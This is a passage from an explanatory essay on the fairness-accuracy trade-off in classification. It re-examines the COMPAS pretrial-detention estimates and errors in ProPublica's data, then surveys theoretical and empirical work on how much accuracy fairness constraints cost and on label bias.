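The 9% is a relative increase in one kind of error, the release of someone who reoffends. Accuracy counts both kinds of error and divides by everybody. When the number of detainees is fixed, the two measures are linked in a simple way. Suppose a constraint makes the court release one would-be offender whom it would otherwise have jailed. That is one more false negative. The court fills the empty place with someone who would not have offended, which is one more false positive. Two decisions that were right are now wrong, so

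loss of accuracy = 2 × (relative increase in crime) × (share of all defendants who are released and reoffend).

If 10 of every 100 defendants were released and reoffended, a 9% increase would add 0.9 to that number and lower accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

The real share was probably smaller. ProPublica counted 652 violent reoffenders in a sample of 4,020 defendants of all races, or about 16%. That sample contained 1,918 black and 1,459 white defendants, who together make exactly 3,377. With a single threshold, the court detains 40% of the black defendants and 18% of the white ones, about 1,030 people. If 16% of each group reoffends, the published false positive rates imply that about 685 of these detainees are harmless and 345 are not. The sample would have about 550 reoffenders, so some 200 of them go free, or 6% of all defendants. (ProPublica did not break down the 652 by race, but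 a higher rate among black defendants hardly changes the result. Rounding in the published percentages could move it by about a point either way.)

Of every 100 defendants, the court detains about 10 who would reoffend and 20 who would not, and releases about 6 who would reoffend and 64 who would not.

| Rule | Extra reoffenders released, per 100 defendants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | – | 74.0% |
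| Conditional statistical parity | 0.24 | 73.5% |
| Predictive equality | 0.42 | 73.2% |
| Statistical parity | 0.54 | 72.9% |

The loss is small because the people who change places differ little in risk. Under statistical parity, about 170 of the roughly 1,000 detainees in the full sample are low risk, and an equal number of higher-risk defendants go free, which adds only about 18 reoffenders to those released. On average, then, the people released are about 11 percentage points more likely to reoffend than the people jailed in their place. This fits Kamiran and Calders's 2011 finding that switching borderline cases lowers accuracy only slightly.

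Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that the trade-off "can be large in practice". A county official might agree, since 18 more violent reoffenders means at least 18 more victims, but would also have to consider the 170 people in jail who would otherwise be at home.

The estimates are also less certain than they look in the table. A test set of 30% contains about 1,000 defendants, and the single threshold releases about 60 who reoffend, so a 9% increase is five or six people. Averaging over 100 splits evens out the chance differences between splits, but it doesn't remove sampling error, because every split draws on the same 3,377 defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues gave no margins of error for the increases in crime.

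### A rule that was never meant to be accurate

Only 16% of the people in this sample reoffend, so a court that released everyone would be correct about 84% of the time. The single-threshold rule prevents the most violent crime for a fixed number of jail places, but it is correct only about 74% of the time.

This is because accuracy is highest when the court detains only defendants with a risk of reoffending above 50%, but to detain 30% of defendants, it has to use a much lower threshold. About a third of those detained would have reoffended, so the threshold must be below a third. Most detentions therefore count as errors, which the court accepts because it considers a violent crime worse than a needless detention.

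Accuracy and public safety can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the court met statistical parity by detaining the riskiest 18% of black defendants instead of 40%, and left its treatment of white defendants unchanged. It would release about 420 more people, of whom at most about a third would reoffend. Violent crime would increase, but accuracy would rise by several points because most of the 420 decisions would change from wrong to right. Corbett-Davies and colleagues ruled out this option by fixing the detention rate. They had a good reason, since their comparison would otherwise have mixed the effect of fairness with the effect of jailing fewer people, which nearly always allows more crime. Still, anyone who cites their result as evidence about accuracy is relying on that choice.

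### Arrests, follow-up and missing outcomes

All of these figures use arrests for violent crime as a proxy for violent crime itself. The 2017 paper defends this on the grounds that the racial makeup of violent arrests matches victims' reports, but later research complicates that defence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports that an offender's chance of arrest varies with the place and the type of crime, and that for assault and robbery it is generally higher for white offenders than for black ones. Critics of arrest data usually expect the opposite bias. If this pattern held in Broward County, the records would understate the risk posed by black defendants relative to white ones, and the true cost of parity could be higher than the estimate.

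In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued more generally from the same finding that even violent arrests, which many researchers regard as an unbiased measure, vary with race, and that no better record exists to correct them against. The group, which included criminal justice researchers as well as computer scientists, listed several other problems with using the COMPAS data to test algorithms.

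Pretrial detention ends when the case does, but the records count arrests over two years. If a case closes after six months and the defendant commits a robbery a year later, no decision about pretrial release could have prevented it. The 9% therefore includes some crimes that the release rules being compared do not affect. With a shorter follow-up, the percentage might stay the same if early and late crimes are spread across defendants in the same way, but the number of crimes involved would fall.

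Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if released. The sample leaves out people who had no violent arrest and spent too long in custody to complete two years outside. Suppose judges held the most dangerous defendants for reasons that do not appear in the data, such as threats to a witness. The defendants they released would then be safer than others with the same age and record, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk of the whole population. If judges were also stricter with one race, the error would differ by race. It is unknown whether this would raise or lower the estimated cost of fairness.

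Bao and colleagues also stressed that judges often depart from the recommendations of risk tools. The Broward County estimates assume that a court applies its thresholds automatically. Real judges might partly undo the fairness constraint or prevent less crime than estimated.

### Errors in ProPublica's files

ProPublica made its own mistakes in assembling the records, and at least one appears to affect the 2017 sample. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, described the main mistake in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica stopped collecting criminal records at the start of April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. It correctly dropped these people if they had not reoffended, but wrongly kept them if they had. As a result, the file for crimes of all kinds included 998 reoffenders who should have been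 dropped, almost a third of all the reoffenders in it.

Barenstein focused on that file but noted that the violent-crime file has the same fault. Corbett-Davies and colleagues described their sample using the same rule, under which defendants either had a violent arrest within two years or went two years without one, so their sample probably inherited the surplus.

The surplus reoffenders should not change the 9% much. In the file that Barenstein corrected, they had nearly the same mix of low and higher COMPAS scores as the other reoffenders. If this is also true of the violent ones, removing them would reduce the number of released reoffenders by about the same proportion under every rule, and the ratio between rules would barely change. The loss of accuracy would be smaller, because it depends on how many reoffenders there are. If the surplus is again almost a third, the accuracy lost under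 statistical parity falls from about 1.1 points to about 0.8.

A less famous error may matter more. Barenstein noted in a footnote that ProPublica's published violent-crime file leaves out everyone who was rearrested only for a non-violent offence. These people should have stayed in the data as people who did not reoffend violently. The 2017 sample seems to leave them out too, although its written description would include them. Removing the other races from ProPublica's sample of 4,020 leaves exactly as many people as the 2017 sample contains. In ProPublica's sample, 16% reoffended violently, compared with 736 of 6,454, or 11%, in the larger file that ProPublica used for its tables of errors in predicting violent crime.

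Someone who is arrested again for theft or drugs is likely to have a long record and a fairly high risk score. Leaving such people out of the data removes high scorers who turn out not to be violent, so violent crime looks easier to predict than it is. This probably makes the single threshold's advantage over other rules look larger than it would in complete data. Measuring the difference would require refitting the model.

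The remaining faults are minor. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that the COMPAS score was matched to the wrong criminal record in 3.75% of them. It also calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the date of the score, so the recorded ages are all slightly too high.

Barenstein thought that the main error might have limited practical importance. Bao and colleagues were more critical of the dataset as a whole and advised against using it to demonstrate new methods. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, repeats the advice but credits the data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues were at least studying the decision that the data came from, so the criticism applies less to them than to many later researchers. But it does mean that the 9% is a rough estimate for one county at one detention rate.

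### From "generally" to "always"

By 2019 many researchers had come to hold the much broader view that making a model fair makes it less accurate. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) called this the consensus of the field and listed the 2017 paper among the works behind it. As an example, they quoted another paper's claim that fairness always reduces accuracy.

The sentence comes from *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, June 2017), where it reads "demanding fairness of models will always come at a cost of reduced predictive accuracy". Wick and his coauthors dropped "will" and "predictive". Berk's group supported the claim with four references, including the paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, which was then circulating as a preprint.

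That reference does not support the sentence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured violent crime at a fixed detention rate, not predictive accuracy. They also wrote that the constrained and unconstrained rules differ "in general" and that one can construct cases where they coincide. Every rule in their experiment used risk scores from the same kind of model, trained in the same way without any fairness constraint, and only the thresholds changed, so the experiment could not show that fairness constraints harm learning.

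Berk and colleagues used the word "always" because of how they defined the "price of fairness", which is the lowest error a model can reach under a fairness constraint divided by the lowest error it can reach without one. Since a constraint only narrows the choice of models, this ratio cannot be less than 1. It can equal 1, in which case the constraint does not raise the lowest possible error.

Berk and colleagues trained regression models on six datasets and added a penalty for treating people from different groups differently when their outcomes were similar. As they raised the weight of the penalty, the models moved towards giving everyone the same prediction, which is perfectly fair by this measure but useless. How quickly accuracy fell depended on the data. In records of law students and of crime in American communities, error grew steadily as the constraint tightened. Another dataset,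 with 3,373 defendants, was almost the same Broward County sample, and error increased only mildly there. For one of their fairness measures, the first improvements in fairness on those data barely increased error, which rose sharply only later. They concluded that the trade-off was "quite domain-dependent" and that practitioners should measure it in their own field.

Wick and colleagues also misread the paper in the other direction. They credited it with the remark that fairness constraints need not conflict with accuracy, since they might simplify a model and help it generalize. Berk and colleagues made that remark about ordinary penalties on a model's complexity, which they contrasted with fairness penalties because only the complexity penalties are meant to improve predictions.

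Corbett-Davies and colleagues are partly responsible for the pessimism. They put "the cost of fairness" in their title and wrote of an "inherent tension" between reducing violent crime and satisfying common notions of fairness. In the abstract, they wrote that the trade-off can be large, but they did not give their largest estimate, 9%, or explain what it was a percentage of.

### What the 2017 authors recommended

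In the paper's closing discussion, Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that it was "ultimately unclear what course of action is best in any given situation". They warned that a factor such as stable housing might be less predictive for minority defendants than for white defendants. They also thought immediate utility might be a poor guide to long-term utility. A bank that favoured minority applicants, for example, might lose money on some loans but help to reverse decades of under-investment, which could eventually leave everyone better off. In that case, a rule that lowers immediate utility would be the better one.

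They leaned towards the single threshold, partly because it avoids a legal problem unrelated to crime rates. With race-specific thresholds, a court may release a black defendant and jail a white defendant who is equally dangerous. American courts would probably subject such a policy to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The government would have to show that it had a compelling reason to classify people by race and that it did so no more than necessary.

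Strict scrutiny is difficult but possible to satisfy. In the case that Corbett-Davies and colleagues cited, *Fisher v. University of Texas at Austin* (2016), the Supreme Court applied it and upheld an admissions policy that considered race. In 2023, however, the Court struck down such policies at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a court that used race-specific thresholds would have a weaker legal case today than in 2017. The argument applies only to government decisions that classify people by race, since other rules govern private lenders and employers. It is also an objection to one way of achieving fairness, not to fairness as a goal.

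Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested several other ways, all compatible with a single threshold. A county could collect more data to make its risk estimates more accurate, which would reduce errors for everyone. It could raise the threshold so that fewer harmless people of any race go to jail, although more crime would follow. It could offer released defendants social services to make them less likely to reoffend. Or it could replace jail with supervision in the community, so that a defendant whom the model wrongly rates as dangerous would report to an officer but keep his job and live at home.

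## Theory since 2017 on the size of the accuracy loss

Since the Broward County estimates, theorists have worked out what determines the size of the accuracy loss from a fairness constraint in general. They mostly assume that recorded outcomes are correct and that the designer knows everyone's true risk, so better training could not avoid the losses they find. The loss depends most on how strongly the information that predicts the outcome also predicts group membership, how many people are close to the threshold, and which criterion the designer imposes. Narrowing a gap between groups also reduces accuracy much less than closing it.

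### Predicting the outcome and predicting the group

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, an early version of their 2018 paper, covered classifiers that cannot see which group a person belongs to as well as those that can. For a person with attributes x, let p(x) be the probability of the outcome and q(x) the probability that the person belongs to Group 1, which makes up a share w of the population. If Group 1 is the group selected more often, the best rule for reducing the gap in selection rates is to select a person when

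p(x) ≥ c + λ(q(x) − w).

Here c is the ordinary threshold, and λ is a number that rises as the designer demands more equality.

Under this rule, a person's threshold depends on how strongly their attributes suggest one group or the other. Suppose the groups are equally large, c is 0.5 and λ is 0.2. Someone whose attributes reveal nothing about group membership has a threshold of 0.5. Someone who is 80% likely to be in Group 1 has a threshold of 0.56, and someone who is 20% likely has one of 0.44. If group membership is an input to the classifier, q(x) is always 1 or 0, and the rule reduces to the two group thresholds of the 2017 theorem, in this case 0.6 and 0.4. The formula also explains why the hiring model of Lipton and colleagues used hair length, which made no difference to p(x) but a large difference to q(x).

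For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the threshold instead of adding to it. It also depends on a different probability, the probability that a person with both these attributes and the outcome belongs to Group 1.

Menon and Williamson then calculated the loss. Each decision that the constraint reverses lowers utility by the distance between p(x) and c. The overall loss is the average of that distance over the whole population, counting zero for everyone whose decision stays the same. The loss is large when the people whose attributes most clearly mark them as members of one group also have risks far from the threshold. They describe this as alignment between predicting the outcome and predicting the group.

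If the attributes predict the outcome but are unrelated to group membership, any rule based on them selects equal shares of both groups, so requiring statistical parity does not reduce accuracy. It also does not reduce accuracy if the attributes reveal the group perfectly but both groups have the same mix of risks. The constraint reduces accuracy only when the same information predicts both the outcome and group membership.

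One of their illustrations shows how much the accuracy loss can vary. Each person has a single attribute x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone with x above 0 has the outcome, and everyone with x above some number t belongs to Group 1. A classifier that checks whether x is positive is always right. If t is 0, Group 1 is exactly the people with the outcome, and any rule that satisfies statistical parity is right half the time. If t is 0.5, Group 1 is the top quarter of the population. All its members have the outcome, as do a third of everyone else. The most accurate rule that satisfies parity selects a third of each group and is right 83% of the time. If t is 0.9, the most accurate such rule is right 97% of the time, partly because Group 1 is so small.

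Menon and Williamson also established two general facts about the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models for which neither fairness nor accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. First, accuracy does not fall until the designer asks for more fairness than the unconstrained classifier already provides. Second, the frontier is convex beyond that point, so each further reduction of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. They proved convexity for the difference between selection rates, but not for the ratio, which American employment law uses.

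### A floor set by base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if groups have different base rates, a classifier that selects the same share of each group (statistical parity) must make at least a certain number of errors.

1. In a group with base rate b, at least a share |b − s| of the decisions are wrong. If half the group has the outcome and the classifier selects only 30%, it must miss at least 20%.
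2. By the triangle inequality, |b₁ − b₂| ≤ |b₁ − s| + |s − b₂|.
3. Therefore the two groups' error rates add up to at least |b₁ − b₂|.

If a classifier selects two groups at equal rates, their error rates add up to at least |b₁ − b₂|, the difference between the groups' base rates. This holds for every algorithm, however good its data, and it means that at least one group has an error rate of |b₁ − b₂|/2 or more. If the designer tolerates a gap g between the selection rates, the minimum sum drops to |b₁ − b₂| − g. No higher minimum would hold in every case. When everyone in one group has the positive outcome and no one in the other does, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is wrong about all of one group and none of the other, so the error rates add up to exactly 1, the difference in base rates. The sum counts both groups equally, so a classifier's overall error can still be low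 if the group it serves badly is small.

The theorem puts a floor under errors, not under the loss that the constraint causes. In the example with two risk densities, the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3, so the error rates must add up to at least 33 percentage points under statistical parity. But they already add up to 50 points without any constraint, and the theorem does not show that parity raises them at all. (It does, to 61.)

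The same is true of Zhao and Gordon's own experiment, which used census records from 1994. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned over $50,000, so the floor is 19.7 points. They trained a neural network to predict high income, while a second network, the adversary, was trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features. The more weight they gave the adversary, the more strongly training penalized the first network for features that revealed sex.

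| Weight on the adversary | Gap in selection rates (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 | 27.5 | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 20.1% |

The results agree with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they concluded, but every sum in the table is well above 19.7, so the theory would also have been consistent with no loss at all. The table shows that the network could remove five sixths of the gap while losing 0.9 points of accuracy. Closing the rest of the gap did not require the jump in error in the last row. Changing the decisions of the network in the row above for 3.2% of the women would close the gap completely. Women made up about a third of the sample, so this would affect about 1% of people and raise the overall error to 17.7% at most. The rest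 of the increase to 20.1% must come from the training method.

The lower bound matters more as predictions improve. Hardt and colleagues had noted that a perfect predictor violates statistical parity whenever base rates differ, so making it satisfy parity would introduce errors. It already satisfies equal opportunity, so that constraint would not reduce its accuracy.

### Why better training does not close the gaps

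Unconstrained classifiers also tend to violate the parity criteria more reliably as they become more accurate. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved this for risk scores before thresholding in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. They compared a score's prediction error, measured here as average squared error, with that of the best possible score, which uses all the attributes and group membership. The difference is the excess error.

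They first showed that a score's average deviation from calibration within groups is at most 4 × √(excess error). Ordinary training therefore produces calibrated scores without anyone asking for them, provided the attributes reveal enough about the group and the model is flexible enough to use them. The criteria based on error rates behave differently. Among people with the same outcome, take the distance between each group's average score and the overall average, and average these distances. For this gap, Liu and colleagues proved that

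gap ≥ N × D − 2 × √(excess error).

N is the share of the variation in outcomes that the attributes and the group leave unexplained, and D is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. A poor score can have a small gap by accident, or because it is similar for everyone. As training improves the score, the last term shrinks and the gap can no longer be smaller than N × D. In the two-density example, N is 2/3 and D is 1/6, so the minimum gap is 1/9, or about 11 points on a 100-point scale, which is exactly the gap in the true risks.

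For statistical parity, which compares average scores regardless of outcome, the floor under the best score is D itself. If the designer finds attributes that explain more of the outcome, N falls, and with perfect prediction the floor for the error-rate gap disappears. The floor for statistical parity doesn't change, because D depends only on base rates.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression on census data. As they added training examples, a given score came closer to corresponding to the same outcome rate in every group. The discrepancy between racial groups approached zero, but the error-rate gap did not shrink.

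Their inequality also implies that a score with no gap must have an excess error of at least (N × D/2)². In the example this is 0.003, compared with a squared error of 0.167 for the best possible score, so the minimum loss is under 2%. It is small partly because it depends on the square of the difference in base rates, so halving that difference reduces the minimum loss to a quarter. The loss from moving a threshold depends on a similar square.

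### The square law

Suppose a designer raises one group's threshold from its best value, c, to c + e. The people affected are those with risks between the two values. If f is the density of risks in the group at c, they make up a share of about f × e. For each of them, the change costs the distance between the person's risk and c, which ranges from 0 to e and averages e/2. So

change in selection rate ≈ f × e,

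loss of utility ≈ f × e²/2 ≈ (change in selection rate)²/(2f).

Doubling the correction quadruples the cost. This is why, as Kamiran and Calders had found, it is cheap to switch borderline cases first.

With two groups, the designer can move both thresholds. If the groups make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the population and have densities f₁ and f₂ at c, the cheapest way to reduce the gap in selection rates by r costs

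loss of utility ≈ r² / [2(f₁/w₁ + f₂/w₂)].

The accuracy loss is therefore smaller when many people have risks near the threshold. It is also smaller when one group is small, because the designer can move that group's threshold a long way without affecting many people. The loss per member of the small group may still be large.

In the two-density example, both densities are 1 at the threshold and each group is half the population, so the formula gives a utility loss of r²/8. Accuracy falls by twice as much, or r²/4.

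| Gap in selection rates | Thresholds | Accuracy | Points lost | Points lost by the square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.500, 0.500 | 75.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 points | 0.548, 0.452 | 74.8% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 25 points | 0.612, 0.388 | 73.5% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 points | 0.671, 0.329 | 71.4% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| None | 0.707, 0.293 | 69.5% | 5.5 | 6.3 |

Halving the gap lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points, and closing it lowers accuracy by about 5.5. Removing the first 10 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, while removing the last 10 lowers it by 1.9. The square law slightly overstates the losses here because the risks become denser as the thresholds move apart, so smaller moves are enough to narrow the gap by the same amount.

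Allowing a small gap in selection rates therefore reduces the accuracy loss considerably. The 80% rule of thumb in American employment law, for instance, permits such a gap. In this example, thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 satisfy the rule, with selection rates of 56% and 44%, and reduce the loss from 5.5 points to 3.4.

The law fails if nobody is near the threshold. In Menon and Williamson's illustration, where x determines the outcome, every reversed decision is a clear mistake and the accuracy loss rises in a straight line. When they replaced the certain outcomes with probabilities that rise smoothly with x, the frontier curved. Kamiran and Calders's 2011 formula for classifiers with only yes-or-no outputs is also a straight line, because such outputs place nobody near the threshold.

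The effect is easy to see if we keep the base rates of the two-density example and change only what the designer knows.

| What the designer knows | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, statistical parity | Accuracy, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only each person's group | 66.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Risks as in the two-density example | 75.0% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
| Every outcome | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |

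Statistical parity lowers accuracy by 16.7 points when the designer knows almost nothing or everything, but by only 5.5 in between, where there are many borderline cases. In the last row the error rates add up to 33.3 points, which is Zhao and Gordon's lower bound. Better information can therefore increase the accuracy lost to statistical parity, even though the constrained classifier becomes more accurate in every row. The loss from equal opportunity shrinks with each step.

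### Estimating the best possible frontier

To tell whether its fair model had to lose accuracy, a company needs to know both how much accuracy the model lost and how well the best possible classifier could do. The Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible error on a given distribution of data, and each fairness constraint has a corresponding best classifier among those that satisfy it.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate the errors of these rules in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. They started from Zeng and colleagues' threshold formula for statistical parity and a similar one for equal opportunity. Let w be a group's share of the population and b its base rate.

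| Constraint | Threshold for the group selected more | Threshold for the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 1/2 + k/(2w) | 1/2 − k/(2w) |
| Equal opportunity | 1/(2 − k/(wb)) | 1/(2 + k/(wb)) |

For equal opportunity, the group "selected more" is the one with the higher true positive rate. k is 0 without a constraint and increases as the permitted gap shrinks. In the two-density example, full equal opportunity requires k = 0.152, which gives the thresholds of 0.648 and 0.343 found earlier.

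The formulas do not give the k for a given gap. But the gap shrinks steadily as k rises, and Sharma and colleagues proved that k never needs to exceed a known limit, which for statistical parity is the larger group's share of the population. A computer can therefore find k by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding half of it. Sharma and colleagues use soft labels, which give each person's probability of having the outcome instead of a yes or no.

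1. Split the soft labels into two sets. Use the first to estimate the groups' shares and base rates, and calculate the thresholds for a trial value of k.
2. Apply these thresholds to the second set. A selected person with a soft label of 0.7 adds 0.3 to the expected number of errors, and a rejected person with the same label adds 0.7.
3. Calculate the gap between the groups, adjust k, and repeat until the gap is the desired size.

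The method doesn't require training a fair model or even seeing the attributes. Sharma and colleagues tested it on simulated data, census income data and photographs that many people had labelled, using the share of votes as the soft label. Their estimated limit had lower error than the frontiers of three existing fairness methods. A fourth method produced a lower curve for statistical parity, which they attributed to the method optimizing a different quantity. Many of the existing methods were also noticeably worse than the limit when no fairness was required, so part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from fairness was ordinary training error.

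The estimate depends on the accuracy of the soft labels. For the census data, these came from a logistic regression, and step 2 uses the same labels to estimate how often they are wrong. If the regression is overconfident, the estimated limit is too optimistic. If it misses patterns that a better model would find, that model could exceed the estimated limit.

Wilms and Heitz showed that finding the frontier takes even less information, because it depends only on how risks are distributed within each group. An auditor does not need an accurate prediction for any individual. The auditor can test every pair of thresholds on a fine grid and keep the pairs that no other pair beats on both accuracy and equality. On census data, they used a simple logistic regression to build a frontier this way, and it was better at every point than the frontier of an earlier method that trained a model for accuracy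 and equality together. The earlier method's lack of access to people's sex could not explain the difference, because that method was less accurate even without any demand for equality, when both methods should have used a single threshold of 0.5.

Their work also shows that the best trade-offs can look strange. In a simulated case, a positive decision helps people who have the outcome and harms those who do not, like a drug that saves the sick but has severe side effects. Fairness here means that the two groups being compared benefit equally on average. As the designer demands more equality, the best rule is to treat more of the better-off group, until everyone in it is treated. After that, the best way to narrow the gap is to withhold the drug from the members of that group most likely to need it.

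Other researchers have estimated what is possible with one particular trained model. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, put the confusion tables of two groups side by side, which gives eight numbers. Accuracy is a sum of some of these numbers. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are linear equations in them, while equal precision is quadratic. It is then possible to search for the best eight numbers without searching through models. With no further restrictions, the search shows which criteria conflict in principle. A version for a specific model allows only tables that could result from adjusting that model's outputs.

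Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, developed the version for specific models. They approximated the highest accuracy a model can keep as the fairness constraint gets stricter, using a set of convex optimization problems, which computers can solve reliably. They also proposed retraining only the last layer of a neural network, with a separate constant added to each group's scores. In a binary classifier, adding these constants has the same effect as building a separate threshold for each group into the network.

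### When the goal is equal error rates

Some designers care less about selection rates than about whether the model is wrong equally often for each group. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) studies this goal and finds that the conflict with accuracy depends on the model's inputs.

The inputs are "group-balanced" if Group 1 has the lower error rate under the algorithm that is most accurate for Group 1, and Group 2 has the lower error rate under the algorithm that is most accurate for Group 2. They are "group-skewed" if the same group has the lower error rate under both algorithms.

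With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from one of these algorithms to the other and passes through a point where the error rates are equal. Moving along it always lowers one group's error rate and raises the other's. With skewed inputs, the frontier continues past the algorithm that is best for the disadvantaged group. Beyond that point, bringing the error rates closer together requires raising both. Liang and colleagues call this a strong fairness-accuracy conflict and prove that it never occurs on the frontier when the inputs are balanced.

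If the algorithm can use group membership, it can minimize each group's errors separately. Any remaining gap in error rates means that one group is harder to predict, and the designer can close the gap only by making more errors about the other group. In the two-density example, however, both groups already have an error rate of 25% under the single threshold. Requiring equal error rates would therefore not reduce accuracy there, but requiring statistical parity would reduce it by 5.5 points.

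According to *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024), which builds on this work, Liang and his coauthors also proved that excluding group membership from the algorithm's inputs strictly reduces welfare if and only if the other inputs are strictly balanced. In that case the two groups need different rules, but an algorithm that cannot distinguish them has to apply one compromise rule to both.

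### Several criteria at once

Most of these results concern one criterion at a time, and combining criteria can reduce accuracy far more. In any group, the share of people who are selected and have the outcome equals the selection rate times the precision. If a classifier has exactly the same selection rate and precision in two groups, this share is the same in both. The share also equals the base rate times the true positive rate. If the groups have different base rates but the same true positive rate, that rate must therefore be zero, which means the classifier selects nobody who has the outcome.

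Several fairness constraints can be easier to meet together when they only have to hold approximately. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) required selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision to differ by no more than 5 percentage points between groups. Their method finds which combinations of true and false positive rates a trained model can reach in each group, then picks the most accurate set of combinations that meets the constraints. Because equal precision is not a linear condition, the method fixes a target for precision, solves the resulting linear problem, and repeats this for other targets.

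They also calculated the accuracy of an "oracle", which uses the outcomes in the test data to adjust the same model in the best possible way. No real designer could do this, but it shows how much of the loss is due to the constraints rather than to limited data. The table shows average accuracy over 50 runs on the COMPAS data, with two groups, and on a newer census income dataset, with five groups.

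| | COMPAS | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68% | 79% |
| Another method, statistical parity only | 67% | 78% |
| All four criteria, Jiang and Dobriban's method | 61% | 69% |
| All four criteria, oracle | 62% | 69% |

Statistical parity alone lowers accuracy by about one point, although the method left gaps of around 6 points in selection rates. Imposing all four criteria together lowers even the oracle's accuracy by 6 points on COMPAS and 10 on the census data. Predicting that no defendant reoffends would be right about 55% of the time on ProPublica's figures, so the 6-point loss is nearly half of the COMPAS model's improvement over that baseline.

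Jiang and Dobriban then tried a different combination of constraints on the census data, requiring equal true positive rates, equal precision and equal false omission rates (the share of rejected people who have the outcome), each to within 10 points. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, again even for the oracle, and the gap in selection rates grew from 24 to 48 points. A method that imposed only equal opportunity was 79% accurate. The oracle can only adjust the outputs of one neural network, so a model with better predictions might lose less.

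## The objection of 2019 that accuracy was measured on biased data

Kamiran and Calders recognized in 2011 that accuracy can be misleading when the recorded outcomes are biased, but they still measured it against those outcomes. In 2019 three groups of researchers used this problem to argue against the idea of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Wick and colleagues simulated biased data and found that fair classifiers were often more accurate than unfair ones when judged by the true labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can help a learner trained on biased data find the best possible classifier. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved that one can always describe ideal data on which fairness and accuracy do not conflict. All three results rest on assumptions about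 a true or ideal world that cannot be confirmed from the biased data.

### Label bias and selection bias

Label bias means that recorded outcomes differ from true outcomes in a way that depends on a person's group. It occurs when a manager underrates minority employees, and it may occur when arrests are used to measure crime.

Selection bias means that a dataset over- or under-represents some combinations of group and outcome. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) suggests the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible case. The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose benefit recipients for audits, and thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. The training data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people were quicker to report foreigners than Dutch citizens who did the same thing, the data contained too many foreign fraudsters and too few Dutch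 ones.

An invented example shows how label bias can reverse the apparent effect of a constraint. An employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 50 people have strong applications, and 80% of those are truly qualified. The other 50 have weak applications, and 20% of those are truly qualified. The records are right about Group A but list half of Group B's qualified people as unqualified, so only 40% of Group B's strong applicants and 10% of its weak ones are recorded as qualified.

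An unconstrained model trained on these records selects the strong applicants in Group A and nobody in Group B. Under statistical parity, the model that fits the records best selects the strong applicants in both groups.

| Rule | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 77.5% | 65% |
| Statistical parity | 72.5% | 80% |

An analyst with only the records would report that the constraint cost 5 points of accuracy, when in fact it gained 15.

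### Scoring the same classifiers twice

Wick and colleagues ran this comparison with trained models. They did not have the true labels for any real dataset, so they simulated people, each with some features, a group, a true label and a recorded label. They drew the features and the true label independently of group, then derived the recorded label from the true one by adding random errors that depended on group, with one setting to control how often the errors occurred. The assumption that the true label is independent of group is known as "we're all equal", a phrase from earlier work by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. The assumption implies that the groups have equal base rates.

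They also used the COMPAS data, treating the two-year rearrest records as the truth and adding label bias to them. Base rates differ between the groups in these data, so they made a second test set by leaving people out until the rates were equal.

They compared three fair classifiers with an ordinary one trained on the biased labels. One used reweighing, a method from Kamiran and Calders that gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if the two were independent. The other two added a penalty for violating statistical parity, so that training minimized

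prediction error + weight × (average score in the protected group − average score in the other group)².

The penalty uses average scores because they change smoothly as the model changes, which standard training methods require. One classifier used a penalty calculated on the training data, while the other, which Wick and colleagues introduced, used one calculated on a large set of unlabelled people. This semi-supervised version is possible because the penalty depends only on people's features and groups. An employer could compute it across all applicants, including those with no performance record.

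They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, and averaged it over the two outcomes, weighting each by how common it was. They repeated every experiment ten times.

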